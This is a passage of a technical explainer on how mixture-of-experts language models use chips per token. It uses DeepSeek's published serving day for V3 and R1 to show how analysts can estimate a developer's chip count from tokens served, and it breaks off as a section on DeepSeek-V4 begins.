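# Hardware requirements per token of mixture-of-experts models, and what they reveal about a developer's compute

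## How a mixture-of-experts model uses hardware for each token

A large language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes each new token from the earlier ones using its parameters, the numbers set during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its parameters to compute each token. Several of the best-known Chinese model families, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, have this design.

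A mixture-of-experts model can need a great deal of memory but little computation, and a chip has separate limits on how much data it can store, how fast it can fetch that data and how fast it can compute. No single figure for the model's size therefore gives the hardware it needs. The hardware needed per token also interests people outside the companies. The United States restricts the sale of its most powerful AI chips to China, and Chinese developers mostly keep their chip counts secret but publish their model designs in detail. If a design determines how much hardware a token takes, the number of tokens a company serves may indicate roughly how many chips it runs.

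### Experts and routing

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, often several dozen, each with two parts. The attention part combines the current token with information from the tokens before it. The feed-forward part then transforms the result, and it usually holds most of the parameters. In each layer, a dense model sends every token through the same feed-forward block. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many such blocks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

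In an example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, one feed-forward block has P parameters, so a layer with eight experts of that size stores 8P parameters. If the router picks two of them for a token, the computation uses 2P. Despite their name, experts rarely correspond to subjects such as mathematics or grammar, and two tokens in the same sentence can go to different experts. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token.

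A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts. The total count includes every expert. The activated count includes only the parameters used to compute one token: those in the chosen experts, any shared expert, and the attention layers, which every token uses. The activation ratio is the activated count divided by the total. Model names sometimes include both counts. For example, "235B-A22B" means about 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion activated, an activation ratio of about 9%.

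According to *Active parameters*, a glossary entry from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, the amount of arithmetic depends on the activated parameters, while the memory capacity needed depends on the total, since every expert has to be in memory in case the router picks it. Raschka adds that a model with 22 billion activated parameters will not necessarily run as fast as a dense model with 22 billion parameters. The experts are usually on different chips, so the software has to sort the tokens by expert and send them to those chips and back.

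### Prefill, decode and the cache

A model serves a request in two phases. In prefill, the chips can process all the input tokens in parallel because every token is already known. In decode, the model generates the output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it.

Decode needs so much memory because of attention. For each token, each layer computes a pair of vectors, a key and a value, that every later token uses. The serving software stores these pairs in a key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. Each new token reads the whole cache and adds one entry. Each request has its own cache because the pairs are computed from that request's text.

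The cache grows in proportion to the context, the tokens the model has to take into account. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate its size using 16-bit numbers. For Mixtral 8×7B, an early open mixture-of-experts model, one request of 128,000 tokens needs a 17.2 GB cache, while the model itself takes up 93.4 GB. The same request would need a 68.7 GB cache with the older dense model LLaMA 2 7B, five times the size of that model.

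Developers have therefore worked hard to shrink the key-value cache. Each layer runs attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, and in the original design each head stores its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, goes further and stores one compressed vector per token in each layer for all the heads to use, but this requires more arithmetic.

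### Three limits of a chip

An AI chip can be limited by its arithmetic speed, memory capacity or memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations it can do per second on numbers with a fractional part, measured in FLOP per second. Memory capacity is how many bytes fit in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is how many of those bytes the chip can read per second. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has 80 GB of memory, which it can read at 3.3 TB per second, and performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16) and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers (FP8). An FP16 number takes two bytes, an FP8 number one, and an FP4 number half a byte, so a coarser format saves memory and bandwidth and usually speeds up the arithmetic too.

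An H100 can do about 600 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A one-byte parameter needs only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so if the chip uses each parameter it fetches for only one token, its arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. To keep them busy, it must use each parameter for about 300 tokens per fetch.

This is easy in prefill, because an input of a few thousand tokens provides a few thousand uses at once. Decode processes only one token per request at a time, so the solution is to decode many requests together. The number of requests in one pass is the batch size.

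### The formulas

Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch AI turned these limits into a set of equations. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, wanted to know how fast and how cheaply a given model could run on given chips, and the part that matters here comes down to five quantities:

- **Weight storage** = total parameters × bytes per parameter. (Weights is another word for parameters.)
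- **Cache size** = layers × stored key and value numbers per layer and token × context tokens × batch size × bytes per number.
- **Arithmetic per token** = 2 FLOP × activated parameters + attention FLOP, where attention FLOP = 4 × layers × heads × numbers per head × context tokens.
- **Bytes read per step** = parameters read × bytes per parameter + the whole cache of the batch.
- **Time per step** = network time + the larger of (bytes read ÷ total bandwidth) and (FLOP of the whole batch ÷ total chip speed).

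A step produces one token for each request in the batch. Chip time per token, the quantity everything else in the subject leans on, is therefore the step time multiplied by the number of chips and divided by the batch size. Its inverse is the throughput, in tokens per second per chip. (Erdil's full equations also count the intermediate results that a chip reads during each step, a smaller item.)

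Erdil takes the larger of the two times rather than their sum because a chip can load the next numbers while it works on the current ones. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, counts cache reading separately, as always limited by bandwidth, and takes the larger of the two times only for the parameters. Both rules give the same answer when memory is the bottleneck.

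Chips don't sustain their advertised speed for long, so Erdil assumes they reach 70% of peak arithmetic and 75% of peak bandwidth in practice. With these assumptions, Erdil's equations matched the prices and speeds of commercial providers fairly well, with one exception. The fastest provider of the dense model Llama 3 70B ran it faster than the equations allowed. Erdil could account for this only by adding speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass.

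### How many experts a batch reads

In a dense model, "parameters read" means all of the parameters, while in a mixture-of-experts model it depends on the batch. Each token uses only a few experts, but tokens from different requests will use different ones, and the chips have to read every expert that at least one token uses.

Let s be the number of experts divided by the number activated per token. If the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, any given token skips a given expert with probability 1 − 1/s. All b tokens of a batch skip it with probability (1 − 1/s)^b. The fraction of experts read is therefore

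1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

With s = 32, for instance 8 experts out of 256, the formula gives the following.

| Batch size | Share of experts read | Expert bytes read per token (batch of 1 = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 22% | 0.90 |
| 32 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 128 | 98% | 0.25 |
| 512 | 100% | 0.06 |

The last column shows that small batches save little. In a dense model, a batch of 8 cuts the parameter bytes read per token to an eighth. Here it cuts them by only a tenth, because the eight tokens mostly use different experts. The saving becomes large only when the batch size is well above s and the batch already uses nearly all the experts. *MoE-CAP* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues) reports that DeepSeek-R1 reads 37 billion parameters at a batch size of 1 and all 671 billion at 1,000.

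*MoESD* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) independently derives the same formula for a study of speculative decoding. Its predictions agreed well with the number of experts that DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE activated on actual text. The paper also solves the formula for the batch size at which reading saturates. With s = 32, the formula predicts that 95% of the experts are in use at 95 tokens. In a smaller example from *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), 16 tokens that each use 8 of 128 experts together use about 82 of them.

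Tokens within a single text do not choose their experts independently. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, measured which experts consecutive tokens use. In models with many small experts, neighbouring tokens shared 20–45% of their experts, compared with the 4–12% expected if they chose independently. Four consecutive tokens in Qwen3-30B used 19.5 different experts per layer, while the formula gives 29.1. This matters for speculative decoding, which runs several consecutive tokens of one request through the model together. An ordinary decode batch contains one token from each of many unrelated requests, so there is less reason to expect as much overlap. In batches of several hundred tokens, the overlap makes little difference because the chips read almost every expert anyway.

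Ranjan and colleagues also found that, at a batch size of 1, the number of bytes was a poor predictor of running time. The expert layers of Qwen3-30B held 67% of its weights but took only 33% of the time on an H100, because the chip read expert weights at 45–49% of its peak bandwidth and attention weights at 22–25%. Both figures are well below Erdil's 75%. At least for small batches, bytes divided by bandwidth is best treated as a minimum time, and real systems can take considerably longer.

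Even when a batch reads every expert, each expert gets few tokens. With 256 requests and s = 32, the average expert works on 8 tokens per step, far fewer than the 300 needed to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. In *The qs Inequality*, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), two researchers at the chip maker AMD, call this one half of a "double penalty". The other half is that idle experts take up memory that could hold the caches of more requests, which keeps the batch small. They calculate that at a context of 128,000 tokens, a dense model of the same quality as DeepSeek-V3 would deliver 4.5 times its throughput.

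The mechanism is sound, but I would not rely on the 4.5 figure. It depends on how large a dense model must be to match a sparse one, and the estimate of that size is based on a comparison of models with 350 million and 1.3 billion activated parameters, far fewer than the 37 billion that DeepSeek-V3 activates.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters in FP8, activates 5 billion of them per token, and caches 10 KB per context token. It serves 256 requests at once, each with a context of 100,000 tokens, on five H100s.

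| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 billion × 1 byte | 100 GB |
| Cache, one request | 100,000 × 10 KB | 1 GB |
| Cache, whole batch | 256 × 1 GB | 256 GB |
| Memory needed | 100 GB + 256 GB | 356 GB of the 400 GB on five chips |
| Bytes read per output token | 356 GB ÷ 256 | 1.39 GB |
| Reading time per token | 1.39 GB ÷ 3.3 TB/s | 0.42 ms of chip time |
| Arithmetic per token, without attention | 2 FLOP × 5 billion | 10 billion FLOP |
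| Arithmetic time per token | 10 billion ÷ 2,000 trillion per second | 0.005 ms of chip time |

The table counts all the weights as read, which is approximately correct. For example, if 2 billion of the activated parameters belong to attention and the other 3 billion come from a pool of 98 billion expert parameters, then s is about 33, and a batch of 256 leaves fewer than one expert in a thousand unused.

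Reading from memory takes over 80 times as long as the arithmetic. A step lasts 21.6 ms, so each user receives about 46 tokens per second, and each chip produces about 2,400. If real bandwidth is 75% of peak, which is Erdil's figure, the chip time per token rises to 0.56 ms and each chip's throughput falls to about 1,800 tokens per second.

A dense model of 100 billion parameters with the same cache would do just as well here. Its arithmetic would take 0.1 ms per token, twenty times as long, but still less than the 0.42 ms of reading, which would not change. The sparse design helps in prefill, where processing one input of 100,000 tokens takes 0.5 seconds of chip time for the sparse model's weights and 10 seconds for the dense model's, not counting attention.

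Epoch AI makes the same distinction in its newsletter. Activated parameters determine the cost in prefill and in slow decoding with large batches, while total parameters matter much more in fast decoding with small batches. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, costs about as much as a dense model of 275 billion parameters in prefill, and about as much as one of 950 billion in fast decoding on short contexts.

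Context length affects the result more than anything else. If the invented model's contexts are only 2,000 tokens long, each cache shrinks to 20 MB. The same five chips can hold 15,000 requests, the bytes read per token fall to 27 MB, and the chip time for reading them falls to 0.008 ms, about a fiftieth of what it was. Reading and arithmetic then take similar amounts of chip time, and the dense model would need twelve times as much chip time as the sparse one.

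Reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic on them when the batch size is about 300 times the ratio of total to activated parameters, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* episode, a blackboard lecture by the head of the chip start-up MatX. For the invented model, that is 6,000 requests. Pope used a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek, which gives 2,400. But the parameter counts from earlier in the lecture, 37 billion activated out of about 700 billion, give a ratio of 19 and a batch of 5,700.

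Such a batch is impractical with long contexts. Six thousand caches of 1 GB each would fill the memory of 75 H100s, and batching would gain little because each request has its own cache to read. At 100,000 tokens of context, the invented model needs at least 0.30 ms per token on H100s, the time it takes to read 1 GB, regardless of batch size.

Memory capacity and bandwidth are also related. An H100 takes 24 ms to read its full 80 GB, so a provider that wants more than about 41 tokens per second for each user cannot read the full memory at every step. Erdil concludes that capacity rarely limits an efficient service on Nvidia chips. Pope's rule of thumb is that a step tends to last about 20 ms because a chip takes that long to read its memory once. The step time in the invented example, where memory is nearly full, fits this rule.

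Erdil uses Mistral Large 2 as a real example, a dense model with a cache of about 360 KB per token. At 100,000 tokens of context, it reads 36 GB of cache for every output token. At $2 an hour for an H100, these reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens. Erdil puts DeepSeek-V3's cache at about 60 KB per token and expects the model to be around six times cheaper when decoding slowly.

### Attention arithmetic, the network and guessing ahead

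The 0.005 ms in the table leaves out the time for attention, where the chip multiplies the new token's vectors against everything in the cache. That time depends heavily on the type of attention.

With grouped-query attention, Erdil's formulas imply that each byte of cache read requires 2g ÷ p operations, where g is the number of heads that share one set of keys and values, and p is the number of bytes per stored number. With eight heads per set and FP16 storage, that is 8 operations per byte. The invented model reads 1 GB of cache per token, so attention adds 8 billion operations, which take 0.008 ms at the H100's FP16 speed. Total arithmetic time is then 0.013 ms, still only 3% of the reading time.

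Latent attention keeps the cache small by having all the heads work from one compressed vector, but during decode every head has to compute over the whole vector. In DeepSeek-V3 the vector has 512 numbers, whereas an ordinary head would handle 128. Each head does four operations per cached number. If the invented model used latent attention with 128 heads and an FP16 cache, it would do 256 operations per cached byte. Attention would then add 256 billion operations, or 0.26 ms, per token.

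That is more than fifty times as long as the arithmetic for the weights takes, and not far short of the 0.30 ms needed to read the cache. Erdil finds that arithmetic often becomes the limit for models with latent attention at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. Pope's lecture leaves attention arithmetic out of its equations because it is generally small, which is reasonable for grouped-query attention but wrong for the latent attention in DeepSeek-V3. An estimate based only on activated parameters will miss most of such a model's arithmetic at long contexts.

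The network adds a smaller amount of chip time. When several chips share a model, they have to combine partial results, four times per layer by Erdil's count. Each exchange between five H100s in one server has a delay of about 8 microseconds, plus 4 to launch the computation. If the invented model has 60 layers, the delays add up to about 3 ms per step, and the chip time per token rises from 0.42 to 0.48 ms. Larger batches also have more data to send. The delays affect fast services most, because they stay the same while the rest of the step gets shorter.

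Speculative decoding instead reduces the amount of cache read per token. If the small model guesses three tokens ahead and the large model accepts each guess with probability 0.8, Erdil's formula gives an average of 2.4 tokens per pass. Since each pass reads the cache once, the invented model's 1.39 GB per token falls to about 0.57 GB. An outsider usually cannot tell how often a provider's large model accepts the guesses.

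### Units for counting chips

Companies own different chips, so analysts convert them into a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's value in H100-equivalents as its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy. One reason, as the worked example shows, is that a chip with twice the arithmetic speed but the same bandwidth would count double while producing hardly any more tokens.

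Utilisation has two meanings, and confusing them can make an estimate wrong by a large factor. Chip-level utilisation compares the arithmetic a chip does with its peak. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, which *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes as realised throughput relative to the vendor-defined peak. Erdil estimates it at about 17% for Llama 3 70B in decode, and expects 50% or more in prefill. The invented model reaches about 1% without attention, although its chips are reading memory at full speed. With latent attention, the same chips would reach about 60% at the same throughput. A low MFU is therefore weak evidence that a company runs its chips badly.

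Fleet-level utilisation is the share of a company's chips that are doing useful work. Demand drops at night, some chips are broken or held in reserve, and others may be running research. A fleet can have high utilisation of one kind and low utilisation of the other.

Effective compute is a measure of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less computation. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with methods that need only a third as much as an older baseline has 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. The efficiency gain is hard to pin down because, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds, the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm is the baseline, and some gains appear only at large scale. A strong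 model can therefore result from many chips or from good methods, and you cannot tell which from effective compute alone.

### From model to chips, and from tokens to chips

The number of chips needed to serve a given number of tokens can be calculated by ordinary multiplication from the model's parameters, cache and number formats, the type of chip, the context length and the batch size. DeepSeek once published both the tokens and the chips for a day of serving its V3 and R1 models, so the calculation can be checked against a real service.

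An outsider who knows how many tokens a company serves per day can work backwards to estimate how many chips it runs. The model's design may be public, but the context lengths, batch size, success rate of the guesses and fleet utilisation usually are not. Suppose a company produces a trillion output tokens a day with the invented model. If contexts average 100,000 tokens, each output token takes 0.42 ms of chip time, so the company needs about 4,900 H100s running at full capacity around the clock. If contexts average 2,000 tokens, it needs about 94. Both figures double if only half the fleet is busy on average, and neither includes the chips needed for prefill.

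The answer also covers only the chips that serve those tokens. Chips that train models or run experiments produce no tokens for customers, so counting them requires a separate calculation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute developers use from the compute they own, since a company can rent chips or let others use its own.

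## A published day of serving DeepSeek-V3 and R1

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published a short article titled "DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview" on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. It reports the tokens served, the chips that served them and the profit margin for 24 hours of the company's public service, from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February, Beijing time. Most of the coverage, such as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, led with the profit margin.

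DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose model and R1 is a reasoning model with the same architecture, so the two can be treated as one service. They ran on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, the H800 differs from the H100 in two ways. It is slower on 64-bit numbers, which language models don't use, and its links to other chips in the same server run at 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s. The H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth therefore also apply to the H800.

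Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures. A node is a server with eight H800s.

| Quantity, over 24 hours | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
| Input tokens read from a cache on disk | 342 billion (56.3%) |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Nodes in use, average | 226.75 (1,814 chips) |
| Nodes in use, peak | 278 (2,224 chips) |
| Input speed per node, cached tokens included | 73,700 tokens per second |
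| Output speed per node | 14,800 tokens per second |
| Average cache length per output token | 4,989 tokens |
| Output speed for each user | 20–22 tokens per second |

The cached input tokens are text that the service had already processed for an earlier request, such as the previous turns of a conversation. The chips load the stored keys and values for these tokens and skip their prefill, which leaves 266 billion input tokens to compute.

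### Checking the figures against each other

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate nodes. At 14,800 tokens per second, a decode node produces 1.28 billion output tokens a day, so 168 billion output tokens take 131.4 node-days. At 73,700 tokens per second per prefill node, 608 billion input tokens take 95.5 node-days. The total for the day is 226.9 node-days, which closely matches the reported average of 226.75 nodes in use.

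The match is so close that DeepSeek probably calculated the speeds by dividing the day's tokens by the node time, so it doesn't independently confirm the totals. It does show that the speeds are averages over all the time the nodes were in service, including slow hours, so a benchmark run at full load would give higher ones. The calculation also implies that about 1,051 chips handled decode and 764 handled prefill, which means output used 58% of the chips while making up 22% of the day's tokens.

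*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a Huawei paper that compares its own results with DeepSeek's, converts DeepSeek's speeds to per-chip rates. Each H800 produced 1,850 output tokens per second in decode, or processed 4,026 uncached input tokens per second in prefill. An output token therefore took 0.54 ms of chip time and an uncached input token 0.25 ms. At the prefill rate, processing the 342 billion cached tokens without the cache would have needed about 980 more chips. Caching therefore saved the equivalent of more than half the fleet, but providers rarely publish the share of input that comes from cache.

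### How latent attention trades memory for arithmetic

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with latent attention that activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token and has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each. With ordinary attention, V3 would store 32,768 numbers per layer for every context token, because each head would need a key and a value of 128 numbers each.

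V3 caches 576 numbers per token in each layer. A matrix compresses the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 512, and the cache stores the result. A second matrix can expand these 512 numbers into a key and a value for any head. Compression and expansion do not preserve the token's position properly, so the cache also stores a 64-number key that encodes the position, which all heads share. Over 61 layers, this comes to 35,136 numbers per token, or 35 KB in FP8.

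DeepSeek runs the attention step in BF16, a 16-bit format, so the cache in this service took 70 KB per token. Zhao and colleagues give the same figure, compared with 327 KB for the dense model Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for LLaMA-3.1 405B, both of which use grouped-query attention. Erdil's figure of 60 KB for V3 is about what the 512 numbers alone take up in a 16-bit format.

The extra arithmetic would be enormous if the chip expanded every cached vector back into keys and values at each step. That would take about 2 billion FLOP per cached token, or 10 trillion FLOP per output token at the average cache length of 4,989 tokens, over a hundred times the 74 billion that the activated parameters need. A rearrangement avoids this. A head scores a cached token by multiplying its query q with the expanded key Wc, where c is the compressed vector and W the expansion matrix, and

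q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

The chip can therefore apply the matrix to the query, once per output token, and compare the result directly with the compressed vectors. Similarly, for the values, the head can add up the compressed vectors first and then expand the sum. The heads must still process all 512 numbers, so Erdil counts four times the attention arithmetic of an ordinary transformer.

For each cached token, an attention head does 576 multiply-add pairs to compute a score, including the position key, and 512 more to add the token to the sum. Each pair is 2 FLOP, so 128 heads in each of 61 layers need 17 million FLOP per cached token. With 4,989 cached tokens, this comes to 85 billion FLOP per output token, more than the 74 billion for the activated parameters.

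Latent attention still saved time for this service. With a cache of LLaMA's size, 516 KB per token, an average request would have had 2.6 GB of cache, and an H800 would have needed 0.78 ms to read it, longer than the whole 0.54 ms that DeepSeek spent on an output token. With latent attention, the cache is 351 MB and takes 0.11 ms to read, while the extra arithmetic adds less than 0.07 ms. DeepSeek's later models compress the cache further.

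### Working back from tokens to chips

The simplest estimate an outsider could make from the token counts and the architecture alone is too low by a factor of about ten. It assumes 2 FLOP per activated parameter, or 74 billion FLOP per token, so the day's 434 billion uncached input and output tokens need 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. An H800 running at its FP8 peak does 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a day, so the estimate comes to 186 chips, while DeepSeek used 1,814 on average.

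Adding attention helps, but less than one might expect. Decode takes the 85 billion FLOP given above. In prefill, the chip expands each key and value once and the whole prompt reuses them, so the heads work on short vectors and need only about 5 million FLOP per pair of tokens. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' figure for training V3, about 250 billion FLOP per token on sequences of 4,096 tokens. A token in such a sequence has 2,048 others before it on average, so attention adds about 10 billion FLOP. Training takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, which gives 3 × (74 + 10) = 252 billion.

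DeepSeek did not publish the average context length for input tokens. If it is the same as the 4,989-token average for output tokens, attention adds 25 billion FLOP per input token.

| | Prefill | Decode | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to compute | 266 billion | 168 billion | 434 billion |
| Arithmetic on weights, per token | 74 billion FLOP | 74 billion FLOP | |
| Chips needed for it at FP8 peak | 114 | 72 | 186 |
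| Attention arithmetic, per token | 25 billion FLOP | 85 billion FLOP | |
| Chips needed for it at BF16 peak | 77 | 165 | 242 |
| Chips needed for all arithmetic | 191 | 237 | 428 |
| Chips in use, from the node-days | 764 | 1,051 | 1,815 |

The estimate is now too low by a factor of four, down from ten. Erdil's assumption that chips sustain 70% of their peak arithmetic speed would raise it to about 610. The remaining factor of three depends mostly on how DeepSeek spreads the model over its chips and has little to do with arithmetic.

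### Spreading the experts over many nodes

V3 takes up 671 GB in FP8 and a node of eight H800s holds 640 GB, so the model needs at least two nodes. For decode, DeepSeek uses units of 18 nodes, or 144 chips. Each chip holds a full copy of everything that every token uses, including the attention layers and shared experts, but only two of the other experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Each of these layers has 256 such experts, and DeepSeek adds 32 duplicates of the busiest ones, for a total of 288, or two per chip.

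Each chip runs attention for its own requests, then sends each token's vector over the network to the chips that hold the token's eight experts. Those chips send their results back. The unit repeats this in all 58 layers that have experts. DeepSeek calls this arrangement expert parallelism.

Spreading the experts over more chips frees memory on each chip, which allows larger batches. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. The 256 experts in each of 58 layers account for 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, which leaves 17 billion that every chip has to hold. The next table compares DeepSeek's unit with the same layout on the minimum of two nodes, at the average cache of 351 MB per request. It leaves out working memory, so real batches would be somewhat smaller.

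| | 2 nodes (16 chips) | 18 nodes (144 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts per chip in each layer | 16 | 2 |
| Weights per chip | 58 GB | 22 GB |
| Room for caches per chip | 22 GB | 58 GB |
| Requests per chip, at most | 62 | 165 |
| Requests in the whole unit, at most | 990 | 23,800 |
| Weights read per output token | 0.94 GB | 0.13 GB |
| Tokens reaching each expert per step | 31 | 740 |

The larger unit reads a seventh of the weight bytes per token, and each expert gets well over the 300 or so tokens needed to keep the arithmetic units busy.

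The actual batches were smaller than the maximum. If a chip produces 1,850 tokens per second and each user receives about 21, the chip serves about 88 requests at a time, and the unit about 12,700. Each expert then receives about 400 tokens per step. DeepSeek splits the batch into two halves that take turns, so an expert processes about 200 tokens at once. This is consistent with the technical report, which gives the usual number as no more than 256.

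*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates how a similar DeepSeek model would run on two nodes of H20s, another Nvidia chip for China, with a batch of 64 and contexts of 8,192 tokens. By the formula from the previous section, 64 tokens use 87% of the experts, so the chips read nearly the whole model to produce 64 tokens. They do only about 11 operations per byte read, compared with about 260 for the February service at 88 requests per chip. The same analysis puts prefill at around a thousand operations per byte even on the two nodes, because the tokens of a long input are processed together as a batch.

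Expert parallelism suits a provider with thousands of simultaneous users, since a smaller provider can't fill such a unit. An outsider can't rely on a published design to know the layout in use. The technical report of December 2024 describes decode units of 320 chips with one expert per chip, but by February 2025 DeepSeek was using units of 144.

### What the chips were waiting for

The 0.54 ms per output token can be compared with the minimum time for each part of the work. The only new quantity is network traffic. Sending a vector of 7,168 numbers to eight experts in FP8 and getting eight results back in BF16 moves 172 KB per layer, or 10 MB over 58 layers. Each chip has a network card rated at 50 GB/s.

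| Work per output token | Calculation | Minimum chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on weights | 74 billion FLOP ÷ 2,000 trillion per second | 0.04 ms |
| Attention arithmetic | 85 billion FLOP ÷ 1,000 trillion per second | 0.08 ms |
| Reading the cache | 351 MB ÷ 3.3 TB/s | 0.11 ms |
| Reading the weights | 22 GB ÷ 88 requests ÷ 3.3 TB/s | 0.08 ms |
| Network traffic to and from experts | 10 MB ÷ 50 GB/s | 0.20 ms |
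| DeepSeek's average | 1 second ÷ 1,850 tokens | 0.54 ms |

The network takes the largest share of the time, and estimates based only on parameters and memory leave it out. If the chips did everything one step after another, a token would take about 0.50 ms. This is close to the time DeepSeek needed, but partly by coincidence, because DeepSeek overlaps the work. While the vectors for one half of the batch travel, the chip computes on the other half. With perfect overlap, a token would take only the 0.20 ms of network time. At the network card's real speed, which Zhao and colleagues put at about 40 GB/s, it would take 0.25 ms, still less than half the time DeepSeek needed.

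During prefill, a chip that processes 4,026 input tokens per second and sends 10 MB for each would also use all of the 40 GB/s. The true traffic must have been lower, because it cannot stay at the network's limit all day and some of a token's experts are in the same node. Time spent sending data over the network is still the most likely reason why prefill used about a quarter of a chip's arithmetic capacity here, when Erdil expects it to use at least half.

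Other engineers have come close to DeepSeek's speeds with open-source software, which makes the published figures credible. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per node on 96 H100s, or 0.36 ms of GPU time per token, for inputs of 2,000 tokens. The shorter context should save around 0.12 ms of reading and attention arithmetic, two-thirds of the difference from DeepSeek's 0.54 ms. vLLM (2025), another open-source project, later reported 2,200 tokens per second on each H200, a chip with more and faster memory.

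The speed a provider promises each user can change the chip count more than any of this. Twenty tokens per second is slow compared with the 116 that gives the best balance of price and speed for V3 in Erdil's model. At that speed, 54 H100s handle 247 requests, and a million output tokens cost $1.10. At the same chip price of $2 an hour, DeepSeek's 0.54 ms of chip time per token works out to $0.30 per million. To serve the day's output at Erdil's speed, DeepSeek would have needed about 3,850 chips for decode instead of 1,051. Erdil's figure assumes speculative decoding with a small helper model. V3 has a built-in module that does something similar, predicting one extra token per pass. According to Zhao and colleagues, its predictions are right 80–90% of the time and make generation 1.8 times as fast. If the February service used it, the memory reads per token were lower than in the table.

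Demand also varies over the day. DeepSeek moves nodes from serving to research and training at night, so the average of 227 nodes is 18% below the peak of 278. The nodes that stay in service also have spare capacity. *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (Mishra, 2025) describes the hourly chart in DeepSeek's article, where theoretical income, which follows the number of tokens, rises and falls sharply, while cost, which follows the number of nodes, stays fairly steady. The profiling records that DeepSeek released the same week, in a repository called *profile data*, also suggest spare capacity. They use 128 requests per chip, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, as a setting close to the live service, while the day's average was about 88 requests per chip.

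The service needed 2,224 chips at its peak, twelve times the 186 of the simplest estimate, but DeepSeek used some of those chips to train models a few hours later, at night. An estimate of the company's total chips would count these twice if it added a separate figure for research to the peak serving fleet.

Uneven load also wastes time. Chips in a unit wait for the slowest one at every layer, so a single overloaded chip holds up 143 others. DeepSeek runs three load balancers: one spreads input tokens over the prefill chips, one evens out requests and cache sizes in decode, and one handles the experts, some of which are always used more than others. The technical report describes updating which experts are duplicated based on live statistics, for example every ten minutes. DeepSeek did not publish how much time is still lost to imbalance, and an outsider cannot calculate it from the architecture.

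### Price is a poor guide to chips

DeepSeek's article put the day's cost at $87,072, which is 1,814 chips for 24 hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each. At R1's list prices of $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 for uncached ones and $2.19 for output, the tokens would have brought in $562,027, for a profit of 545% of the cost. DeepSeek added that its actual revenue was much lower, because V3 is cheaper than R1, the website and the app are free, and prices drop at night.

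The figure is therefore of little use as a measure of profit, but it does show that a token's price can be far above the cost of the hardware behind it. An output token sold for about seven times the rent of the chip time it used. Someone who assumed that income at list prices equalled the rent would conclude that DeepSeek was serving from 11,700 chips, more than six times the real number.

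## DeepSeek-V4 and the cost of long contexts

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released preview versions of two V4 models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion per token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion and activates 13 billion. Their predecessor V3.2 is the same size as V3 and activates 37 billion. At a context of one million tokens, a V4-Pro token needs much less hardware than a V3.2 token, even though it activates a third more parameters. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache at that length, and Flash needs 10% and 7%.

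The savings come from attention, which V4 handles differently from V3.2, and V3.2 was already far cheaper than V3.

### What V3.2 had already saved

V3's attention arithmetic takes 17 million FLOP per cached token, so at that rate a context of a million tokens would take 17 trillion FLOP per output token, about 230 times as many as the activated parameters require.

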